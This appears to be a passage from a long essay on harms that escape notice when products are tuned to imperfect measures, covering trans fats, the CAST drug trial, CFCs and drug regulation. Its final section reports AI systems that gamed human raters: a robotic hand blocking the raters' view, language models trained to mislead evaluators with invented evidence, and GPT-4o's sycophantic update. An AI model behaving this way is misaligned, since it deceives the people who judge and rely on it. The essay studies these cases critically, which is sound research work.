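CSPI petitioned the FDA in 1994 to put trans fats on food labels, and the agency issued a rule in 2003 that took effect in 2006. Schleifer's *Ask Not What Product Labeling Can Do for You* shows that manufacturers cared how the label listed trans fats. CSPI wanted them added to the figure for saturated fat. Companies such as Frito-Lay, which was already working on new sunflower oils, wanted a separate line so that shoppers could see when a product had none. The FDA chose the separate line, partly to encourage companies to change their recipes. By 2009 they had reformulated at least 10,000 products.

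The label also gave manufacturers a new number to aim for. A product with less than half a gram of trans fat per serving could declare zero, and Crisco's makers changed its recipe to get under that limit. Someone who ate four servings with 0.4 grams each would take in 1.6 grams, most of the WHO's recommended maximum of 2.2 grams a day. *Prevalence of Partially Hydrogenated Oils in US Packaged Foods, 2012* (Clapp, Curtis and colleagues, 2014) found partially hydrogenated oil in 9% of 4,340 popular products, and 84% of the products containing it listed "0 grams" of trans fat.

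In 2015 the FDA decided that partially hydrogenated oils were no longer "generally recognized as safe", effective June 2018. By then, CSPI considered artificial trans fat virtually gone from American food. *A Practical Perspective on Confronting the Obesity Epidemic* reports that deaths and hospital stays from heart disease fell after earlier restrictions in Denmark and New York City. Deaths from heart disease have also fallen for other reasons, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

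The WHO recommends that countries either ban these oils or limit industrial trans fat to 2% of the total fat in any food. By May 2025, 60 countries with 46% of the world's people had adopted such rules, according to Down To Earth's *World health assembly* (2025). Resolve to Save Lives' *Enforcing Trans Fat Policies* (2026), a briefing from one of the WHO's partners, gives a lower count of 54 countries a year later. It says many recent adopters struggle to enforce their rules, and some have few technicians who know how to measure trans fat.

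### Drugs that suppressed irregular beats

While researchers were still arguing about trans fats, cardiologists discovered a failure that caused harm much faster. After a heart attack, many people have extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. These patients often feel nothing, but they are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, and doctors expected this to save lives. According to Wiki Journal Club, studies in the 1970s and 1980s had been too small to settle whether it did.

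The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling patients in June 1987. The investigators first gave each patient one or more of the drugs to see whether they reduced irregular heartbeats. 2 Minute Medicine's *The CAST trial* describes the standard for a response as an 80–90% reduction. The investigators then randomly assigned the patients who had responded to receive either a drug or a placebo, without telling the patients or their doctors which. Everyone assigned to encainide or flecainide had therefore already done well on the stand-in measure.

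The investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) gives the final count after an average of ten months:

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients. A third drug, moricizine, stayed in the trial until August 1991, when the investigators stopped testing it early, also because of excess deaths, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*.

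Ordinary monitoring of side effects might not have revealed the danger, because survivors on the drugs seemed to be doing as well as survivors on placebo. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) reports no difference between the groups in fainting, heart failure or non-fatal heart attacks.

A cardiologist who lost two of 20 such patients within ten months would not have learned much from those deaths either. At the placebo group's death rate, there would be about a 15% chance of two or more deaths among 20 patients in that time without any drug.

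### Why trans fats took so much longer

CAST took less than two years to show that two drugs were killing people, whereas trans fats had been in American kitchens for about eighty years before the nurses' study. This is partly because nobody looked hard enough, but the same kind of trial would also have been far more difficult for a food.

At the death rates in CAST, a trial needs only about 370 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between drug and placebo. For trans fats, suppose 0.4% of women on a low-trans diet develop heart disease within eight years, compared with 0.6% on a high-trans diet. A trial with the same chance of detecting that difference would need about 19,500 women in each group, all of whom would have to stick to an assigned diet for eight years. Assigning anyone to the high-trans diet would also have been unethical once there was good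 reason to suspect harm.

The case against trans fats rests on two kinds of evidence with different weaknesses. The feeding trials randomized the order of the diets, so they show that trans fats cause changes in cholesterol, but they were too short and small to measure any effect on heart attacks. The nurses' study counted heart attacks but can't prove what caused them. Some unmeasured habit of margarine eaters could be the cause, but that would be an odd coincidence, because the feeding trials gave reason to expect heart disease from trans fats.

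### How researchers validate a stand-in measure

Defenders of stand-in measures can reply that without them patients would wait years for useful treatments, and most foods would never be tested. Some stand-ins are also more reliable than others. LDL cholesterol, for example, has a good record of predicting whether drugs prevent heart disease.

A stand-in measure must do more than correlate with the outcome. Irregular beats did predict sudden death, but judging the drugs by them led to the wrong conclusion. (A reward model that accurately predicts raters' choices has likewise passed only this first check.) In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a much stricter standard, under which the measure must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. Once researchers know a patient's score, knowing which treatment the patient received should not help them predict the outcome any better.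 CAST's measure failed this standard badly, since patients on the drugs had fewer irregular beats but died more often.

Few measures could fully meet that standard, so researchers look at many randomised trials to see whether treatments that change the measure more also change the outcome more. An early result for LDL came in 1984 from a US government trial of cholestyramine, a drug that lowers cholesterol by trapping bile acids in the gut. Among 3,806 men with high cholesterol, 155 of those on the drug had a heart attack or died of heart disease, compared with 187 on placebo. Total deaths were almost the same in both groups, so sceptics could still doubt that lowering cholesterol saved lives.

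The Scandinavian Simvastatin Survival Study gave stronger evidence in 1994. Simvastatin, like other statins, lowers LDL by reducing the cholesterol the liver makes. Over about five years, 182 of 2,221 heart patients on the drug died, compared with 256 of 2,223 on placebo. In 2010 the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration combined 26 statin trials with about 170,000 participants and found that each reduction of 1 millimole per litre (39 milligrams per decilitre) in LDL cut heart attacks, strokes and related events by about 22%. Later trials found benefits from drugs that lower LDL in other ways, and people who inherit genes for low LDL also have less heart disease. If only statins had shown a benefit, it might have come from something else they do.

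The statin results also show how much LDL can miss. In Mensink and Katan's trial, trans fat raised LDL by 0.37 millimoles per litre compared with oleic acid. If a rise does as much harm as an equal fall does good, the expected increase in risk is:

1/0.78^0.37 ≈ 1.10, or about 10%

The nurses' study found a 50% increase between groups whose diets differed much less than those in the trial. That figure may be too high, or decades of slightly raised LDL may do more damage than five years of statins can undo. Trans fats may also harm the heart in ways that LDL levels don't reflect.

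HDL has a worse record as a target for treatment. Pfizer's drug torcetrapib raised HDL by about 72% and lowered LDL by about 25%, and both changes looked beneficial. But Pfizer stopped its large trial in 2006, after 93 patients on the drug had died compared with 59 in a control group of the same size. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure and may have had other harmful effects. The fall in HDL that Mensink and Katan found may therefore be a sign of the damage trans fats do rather than its cause. Torcetrapib also shows that LDL's good record is much better evidence for a new statin than for a drug that works in an unfamiliar way.

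## Whether trial and error put things right: delays, false alarms and replacements

Companies or governments eventually withdrew or restricted most of the hazardous products in these cases, which gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can correct mistakes as they find them. But correction took weeks for heparin and most of a century for lead. The table dates cases much as the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* does, by the first credible warning and the main action that followed. The table also adds chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that damaged the ozone layer. It omits low-tar cigarettes because governments banned the word "light" but left the cigarettes on sale.

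| Product | First sale or use | First documented warning | Decisive evidence | Removal | Who found the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melamine in Chinese milk | Unknown, but by late 2007 | Pet deaths, 2004 and 2007; parents' complaints, December 2007 | The company's own test, June 2008 | September 2008 | Parents and doctors |
| Contaminated heparin | Late 2007 | Allergic-type reactions, by January 2008 | Identification of the contaminant, spring 2008 | Recalls, January and February 2008 | Dialysis staff, then chemists |
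| Thalidomide | 1957 | Nerve damage, 1959; limb defects, June 1961 | Lenz's questions to parents, November 1961 | Late 1961 in Germany and Britain | Doctors |
| Leaded petrol | 1923 | 1922 | Study of children's teeth, 1979 | 1975 to 1996 in the US; 2021 in the last country | A geochemist and a psychiatrist |
| Trans fats | 1911 | 1957 | Feeding trial, 1990; nurses' study, 1993 | 2018 in the US; still legal in many countries | University researchers |
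| CFCs | About 1930 | 1974 | Ozone records, 1985; aircraft measurements, 1987 | 1996 in rich countries; 2010 elsewhere | Two chemists, then an Antarctic survey |

### What made discovery fast or slow

Doctors or parents noticed the harm from melamine, heparin and thalidomide within a few years at most. In all three cases the injuries were unusual and appeared within months of exposure. When discovery depends on doctors noticing something odd, a distinctive injury seems to matter more than a quick one. The hormone DES took about two decades to cause cancer, but the cancer was so rare that a handful of cases aroused suspicion. Encainide and flecainide killed people within months, but sudden deaths are common among heart patients, so only a randomised trial revealed the danger.

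If the injury is common, researchers need unexposed people for comparison. CAST had a placebo group, and the nurses' study had women who ate little trans fat. A product that sells well for long enough can leave no one unexposed, as leaded petrol had almost done by the 1970s.

Who controls the research also matters. In *The Polluters*, a review of a history of industrial pollution, Howard (2011) describes Robert Kehoe's argument that governments should ban a synthetic chemical only if someone could show an "actual hazard". Kehoe's industry sponsors could review what he published. Howard contrasts him with the physicist Lord Kelvin, who led a British inquiry after arsenic poisoned beer drinkers in Manchester in 1900. Kelvin's commission knew little about the effects of small doses, so it refused to declare any amount acceptable in food or beer.

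Some corrections came before the decisive evidence. Manufacturers recalled heparin before chemists knew what was wrong with it, and the United States began removing lead from petrol four years before Needleman published his study of lead in children's teeth.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

Refrigerators in the 1920s contained ammonia, methyl chloride or sulphur dioxide, and leaks sometimes killed people at home. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, who had found the lead additive, began looking for a safer refrigerant for General Motors, which owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire. He and his colleagues wanted a gas that boiled at a suitable temperature and was neither flammable nor poisonous, and they chose a CFC, a compound of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. In 1930 Midgley demonstrated it to the American Chemical Society by inhaling a lungful and blowing out a candle with it.

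CFCs really were much safer in a kitchen, because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason, nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they last for decades and drift up to the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom emerges unchanged, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone overhead, more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts reaches the ground.

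Selecting by Midgley's criteria therefore favoured the hazard, as in the selection model where harm raises the score. This makes CFCs a better example for Wentworth than leaded petrol, and a clearer one than heparin, since nobody was cheating. No test on users could have revealed the problem, because the damage came from everybody's leaks combined, and a family could live beside its own refrigerator for fifty years without being harmed by the gas inside.

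In the early 1970s the chemist James Lovelock found CFCs in the air all the way down the Atlantic, but he thought they posed no conceivable hazard. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, asked where the gases would eventually go. In *Nature* in 1974, they predicted from laboratory chemistry that CFCs would destroy ozone, though nobody had yet measured any loss. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing CFCs in 1978, but other uses continued.

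In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about a third. The station had taken the same measurement since 1957, so they could compare recent years with earlier ones. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software flagged them as probable errors. Molina and Rowland had expected a slower and more even loss because they did not know that reactions on cloud particles in the polar winter would greatly speed it up.

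Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. That month, research aircraft found high levels of chlorine monoxide where Antarctic ozone was disappearing, but the negotiators signed before the results came out. Later amendments turned the cut into a phase-out. CHE (2013), a health and environment network, cites a United Nations estimate that action from 1987 avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataract. This estimate depends on modelling a world without the treaty. Scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover around the 2060s.

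This correction depended on chemists working out what an apparently harmless gas would do, and customer complaints played no part in it. It was easier because only a few companies made CFCs and the largest expected to sell substitutes. Luck also helped. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, said in his Nobel lecture that if industry had used bromine compounds instead, a catastrophic ozone hole could have covered the whole world in the 1970s, before anyone was prepared for it.

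### What caution cost patients

Longer testing can also hurt people who need the product in the meantime. Economists have studied this harm most closely in the case of the US drug law of 1962, which Congress passed after thalidomide. Companies now had to prove with well-controlled studies that a new drug worked, as well as that it was safe. The law also gave the FDA control over trials in people and ended the rule that approved drugs automatically after 60 days.

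American companies introduced 233 new drugs from 1957 to 1961 but only 76 from 1967 to 1971, according to Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978). The economist Sam Peltzman had argued in 1973 that the 1962 drug law caused the whole decline. He used the relationship between demand for medicine and the number of new drugs before 1962 to predict how many would have appeared without the law, and attributed the shortfall to it.

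Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), summarises Peltzman's estimates. Patients gained about $100 million a year by spending less on useless drugs. They lost $300 million to $400 million from having fewer new drugs and less information about them, and about $50 million from weaker competition, for a net loss of $250 million to $350 million. Peltzman was more tentative about safety, but suggested that Americans would probably be better off accepting a higher risk of another thalidomide to get major advances sooner.

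The FDA replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that important new drugs were appearing as often as ever. Grabowski and colleagues doubted the second claim because most academic lists of important drugs also showed a fall. But they thought Peltzman had blamed the law for changes that could have had other causes. Researchers might have run out of easy discoveries, or thalidomide might have made doctors and companies more cautious even without the law.

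Britain is a partial comparison, because it also went through thalidomide but did not require proof that drugs worked until 1971. New drugs became rarer there too, which suggests that the American law was not the only cause. However, much of the British decline was in drugs discovered in the United States, so the law may have reduced the British numbers as well.

Peltzman's estimate of waste has another weakness. He reasoned that sales of useless drugs would drop as doctors learned that the drugs didn't work, and he found little sign of this four years after a drug's launch. But a doctor can rarely tell from a few patients whether a drug works, so steady sales may mean only that doctors never found out. Peltzman had better evidence from panels of experts, who judged fewer than a tenth of new drugs to be ineffective.

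William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared the individual drugs available in Britain and the United States and concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained by being cautious. The FDA took this more seriously than Peltzman's economics and began to remove the bottlenecks in its approval process. It had approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, partly because one sceptical official could block them. But practolol, one of the British heart drugs that critics said Americans were missing, damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen. Its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

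Regulators have more to fear from approving a bad drug than from delaying a good one. When Alexander Schmidt was head of the FDA, he said the agency could not find any congressional hearing into its failure to approve a drug. People injured by a drug can testify before Congress, but nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if a drug had been approved sooner.

The argument over the 1962 law continues. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes a 2024 article that calls the law a worse tragedy than thalidomide and says it would have done little to prevent the original one. This underrates the law's controls on trials, since Merrell had given thalidomide to about 20,000 Americans under the old rules. Hemphill and Sampat (2025), in *Patents, Innovation, and Competition in Pharmaceuticals*, add that the FDA used the new standard to remove older drugs that didn't work. But longer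 trials also used up patent time. A company that received a 17-year patent in 1970 and finished its trials in 1975 had only 12 years left to recover its costs. Congress restored part of the lost time in 1984.

The right amount of caution depends partly on what people lose by waiting. Americans lost very little by waiting for another sleeping pill in 1960, but Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, found that faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits".

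### How often alarms are false

Governments also sometimes restrict things that turn out to be harmless. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 supposed examples, many from books by people who thought regulation excessive. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk was not real.

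They classified 28 of the 88 risks as real and 32 as still undecided. Regulators had never acted in 11 cases, and another 13 involved either a second hazard or a trade-off between two risks. The other four were false alarms: a swine flu outbreak, the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food and a disease of maize.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that an earlier version of the study had labelled risks as real without evidence of harm. He argued that in some cases it treated deliberately cautious assumptions as facts, or assumed that children had swallowed contaminated soil. The 32 undecided cases matter even more, because the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36 if all of them involved harmless things that regulators had restricted.

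The definition also leaves out alarms that frightened the public without changing the rules. After a small study in 1998 suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, fewer British parents vaccinated their children. Much larger studies found no link. Hansen and Tickner list this as an unregulated alarm because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine.

Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but they conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed hazards. Their list can't establish this, because the 88 cases aren't a random sample of all the warnings that regulators had acted on. The list does show that many well-known complaints about overregulation concern real or unresolved risks.

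Animal tests can also make a safe product look dangerous, the reverse of what happened with thalidomide. Saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, and in 1977 the United States required a warning label. Scientists later concluded that the rats' cancers arose in a way that doesn't apply to people. The mistake did fairly little harm, because saccharin stayed on sale.

The swine flu alarm cost much more. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and every new flu strain scientists had seen until then had led to a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but officials thought distribution would take too long. Two small studies, one on six volunteers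 and one on monkeys, suggested the virus was mild.

About 40 million people had been vaccinated when the government stopped the programme in December. Doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The rate was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000 among vaccinated people, and less than 1 in a million among others. At those rates, 40 million people would have 200 to 400 cases if vaccinated and fewer than 40 if not. By the rule of three, a trial would have needed 300,000 people with no cases to rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000, so realistically only follow-up after release could have found the problem.

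The epidemic never came. The programme cost about $125 million, and the lawsuits that followed cost roughly another $100 million. Even so, Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision was obviously wrong. The 1968 flu pandemic had killed about 33,000 Americans and cost $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented all the economic damage from a similar pandemic, the programme was worth its eventual cost as long as the chance of such a pandemic was above about 6%. If it could have prevented half the damage, the threshold was about 12%. Waiting with a stockpile might still have been better than either vaccinating everyone or doing nothing.

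### What replaces a banned substance

Removing a hazard does less good if its replacement is also harmful. Manufacturers use bisphenol A (BPA) to make hard, clear plastic and to line food cans, and once widely used it to coat till receipts. It weakly imitates the hormone oestrogen. As shoppers and governments turned against it, many companies switched to bisphenol S (BPS), which has a similar structure, and could then advertise their products as "BPA-free". Johanna Rochester and Ashley Bolden reviewed laboratory studies of BPA substitutes in 2015 and found that BPS's hormonal effects were about as strong as BPA's.

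That doesn't prove either chemical harms people at ordinary doses. The European Food Safety Authority cut its tolerable daily intake of BPA by a factor of 20,000 in 2023, while the FDA has long held that the amounts in food are safe. Hansen and Tickner mention that some scientists consider restrictions on BPA excessive. But if BPA is dangerous because it imitates oestrogen, switching to BPS may achieve little.

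A ban on one named substance encourages manufacturers to switch to a close chemical relative that nobody has tested. The relative is likely to work in the same factory and do the same job, and no studies yet show that it is harmful. But its similarity also makes it more likely to share the hazard. Suppose a banned chemical does 100 units of harm a year, and its replacement has a 60% chance of being just as bad and is otherwise harmless. The ban then prevents only 40 units a year on average. If regulators need ten years to gather evidence against each chemical in a family of five, one after another, the last could stay on sale for fifty years. The European Union's 2024 ban on BPA in most food packaging partly addresses this by also covering other bisphenols that the EU classifies as hazardous.

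Replacements for lead in petrol have had mixed results. Angrand and colleagues warn against using benzene or manganese. Benzene causes leukaemia, and manganese can damage the nervous system at high doses, although its effects at the levels from fuel are less certain. American refiners also used MTBE, which leaked from underground tanks into drinking water. Santa Monica, California, lost about half its water supply to MTBE contamination in 1996. People can taste MTBE at very low concentrations, so they noticed it much sooner than they could have noticed lead. None of these additives is known to have done as much damage as lead, and removing lead was worthwhile even though the substitutes were imperfect.

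Hydrofluorocarbons replaced CFCs in some uses. They don't destroy ozone, but they can warm the climate more than a thousand times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Many CFCs were even stronger greenhouse gases, so the switch still helped. In 2016 governments agreed to reduce hydrofluorocarbons too.

Regulators can sometimes reduce a hazard without replacing the product. Nitrites in bacon prevent botulism, a deadly form of food poisoning, but can form cancer-causing chemicals. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture let producers keep using nitrites but required them to use less and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. Hansen and Tickner report that the nitrite left in cured meat fell to a fifth of its former level over about 20 years, without weakening the protection against botulism.

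### Hazards missing from the list

Every product in the table has a known harm, so the table can't show how often people fail to discover one. Suppose 30 of 100 hazardous products cause distinctive injuries and the other 70 make common illnesses slightly more common. If people discover nine in ten of the distinctive harms and one in ten of the others, a historian will find 27 of the first kind and 7 of the second. Almost 80% of the known cases will involve distinctive injuries, although only 30% of the hazardous products cause them. The 66 undiscovered hazards will be missing from any calculation of how long discovery takes.

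Carefully tuned products that harmed nobody are also missing, because few people write histories of them. The first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* covered only hazards that governments had been slow to address. Its editors asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution but received none they considered suitable.

A fairer count starts with products chosen before anyone knows how they will turn out. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) did this by following all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Companies withdrew only three for safety reasons, but 71 of the 222 (32%) had a withdrawal, a new prominent warning or an FDA safety announcement. The first of these typically came about four years after approval, and the count leaves out any problems that nobody found.

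## Whether training on human ratings favours harms that raters cannot see

AI researchers can train the same model twice with different ratings and compare the results, which is impossible for a past case like thalidomide. Several teams have run such comparisons or something close to them, but many of the recent experiments use automated scores, so they are only indirect evidence about human raters.

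### History: a hand that only appeared to grasp

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained programs by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which was better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports that the method needed human feedback on less than 1% of a program's interactions with its simulated world. One simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which a person made in less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), this backflip was more elegant than one trained with a scoring rule that the researchers had spent two hours writing.

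The same method produced the robotic hand that blocked the raters' view of an object instead of grasping it. The raters saw a flat picture and couldn't judge depth. Training reinforced whatever movements they preferred, so the program could pass the test without understanding cameras or people.

The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. They could do this because they had noticed the trick and knew what information the raters lacked.

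### History: wrong answers that convinced more people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training could make a language model more convincing without making it more accurate. In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a set problem. The researchers could check the answers in both tasks.

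For the questions, the team tried two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other imitated general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. The team had too few human ratings to build a reward model for programs. People in a pilot study had checked each program with two or three simple tests, so the team instead rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests.

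They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The readers had three minutes for each question and the students had ten for each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that people accepted |
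|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three versions of the experiment, but the answers were hardly more accurate. In the first version, readers were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

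After training, the model invented more believable evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. Its programs became harder to read, so the students had to rely on tests they wrote themselves. One faulty program passed all of a student's tests but only 26.8% of the official tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its mistake was easy to find.

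Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding answers that were actually correct. Accuracy improved, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the damage.

### What a replication found

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work and noticed that their trained models had learned to answer about 98% of the questions with the same letter, A or B.

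They traced the problem to the original code. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes), but the code cut each one to fewer than 500. By another AI model's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the passage. The assistant therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't detect when it did.

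Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with general preferences, using a newer model that could reason before answering, and showed the whole passage to both this model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had fallen from about 52% to 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the passages again, the newer model learned to do little more than guess, although its accuracy no longer fell.

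Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply printed with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They point out that many companies lack the computing power to train on long documents and that real raters don't have time to check a long document for every answer.

The reply has some force, since Wentworth worries about raters who can't check the source. But the assistant couldn't see the source either, which is a different problem. Together, the two experiments suggest that training on ratings favours persuasion when a model has no practical way to score well by being right. If the model can find the right answer and the reward model can recognise it, training may make the model more accurate.

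The replication didn't repeat most of the original study, including the human evaluations, the other reward model and the programming task. The code shortened roughly a third of the programming problems, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. They accept that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they think the problem in real products comes from users' feedback rather than from paid raters' feedback.

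### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT every week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with or flattered users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that it validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

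OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. They cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

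A small change in the balance of signals can reverse the direction of training. Suppose that a certain amount of flattery loses 1 point on the main signal but gains 3 points from users' thumbs. If the thumbs carry a share w of the total weight, the net reward for that flattery is:

3w − (1 − w) = 4w − 1

Flattery lowers the model's score by 0.2 points when w is 20%, so training discourages it, but raises the score by 0.2 points when w is 30%, so training encourages it.

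Before release, OpenAI's new version of GPT-4o did well on the standard tests of behaviour. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version while others keep the old one. The safety tests that could block a release were mostly about malicious users. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance on AI, but no release test measured either problem.

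Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback clearly showed a problem. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to let testers' impressions block a release even when the metrics were good.

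This case supports all three views of how products come to harm people. Tuning to users' approval probably increased the flattery, managers overrode a warning from testers, and the company corrected the mistake within days. But OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment and includes no comparison with a version trained without users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

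The correction may have been quick because the change was abrupt. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. If each had made the model slightly more flattering, users would have had less reason to complain about any one of them.

### Why people reward flattery

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked whether people like advice that worsens their judgement. They first compared 11 AI models with human advisers. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 48% more often than people did.

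They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had decided that every one of these writers was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from the forum, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a critical AI model over eight rounds of conversation.

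| Effect of flattery compared with criticism | Imagined disputes | Own disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | up 62% and 43% | up 25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | down 28% and 21% | down 10% |

When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Yet participants rated flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. Many called it objective, fair or honest. Their judgement of the dispute did not differ significantly with the reply's tone, warm or neutral, or with whether they thought a person or an AI had written it.

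People enjoyed the flattery and also took it as evidence that the advice was good. Smokers made the same mistake when they took smoothness as a sign of safety.

The experiments had no neutral group because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves. In the live conversations, no outsider had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel justified. The study measured intentions after one session and did not check whether anyone later made peace with a friend.

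Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on the ratings they collected. But they found that the harmful quality raises the score, which is the condition under which selection increases an unseen harm.

### How a slight preference grows

Training can produce a lot of flattery even if raters don't strongly prefer it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes when a bias in people's preferences makes the reward model biased and then changes the assistant's behaviour. How large the change can be follows from a standard result about RLHF.

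Suppose an assistant can give either a flattering or a candid answer, and the two are otherwise equally good. A rater prefers the flattering one with probability p, and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting point. If training finds the best possible balance between the reward and the penalty, then:

odds of flattery after training = odds before × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

Suppose 10% of answers are flattering at the start and raters prefer flattery only 55% of the time. With the penalty β at 0.1, training raises the share of flattering answers to about 45%. With a weaker penalty of 0.05, the share rises to about 86%.

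But the same formula amplifies a slight preference for honesty. With β at 0.1, if raters choose the flattering answer only 45% of the time, the share of flattering answers falls from 10% to about 1.5%. Developers could therefore greatly reduce flattery by getting raters to favour honest answers even slightly more often, for example by giving them time to check the facts.

Misleading language can increase along with ratings. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF increased the number of answers with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80% of all answers. On a test of political neutrality, RLHF also made vague or evasive wording about 9.8% more common and empty rhetoric about 6.1% more common. Unsupported claims and technically true but misleading statements each rose by about 4%. The higher ratings could still reflect real improvements, but they didn't guarantee more straightforward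 answers.

### When a program does the scoring

The strongest recent evidence about tuning to a score comes from training with automated graders (programs or AI models that mark a model's work) rather than human raters. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether such training teaches a model to do what its grader rewards even when its developers want something else.

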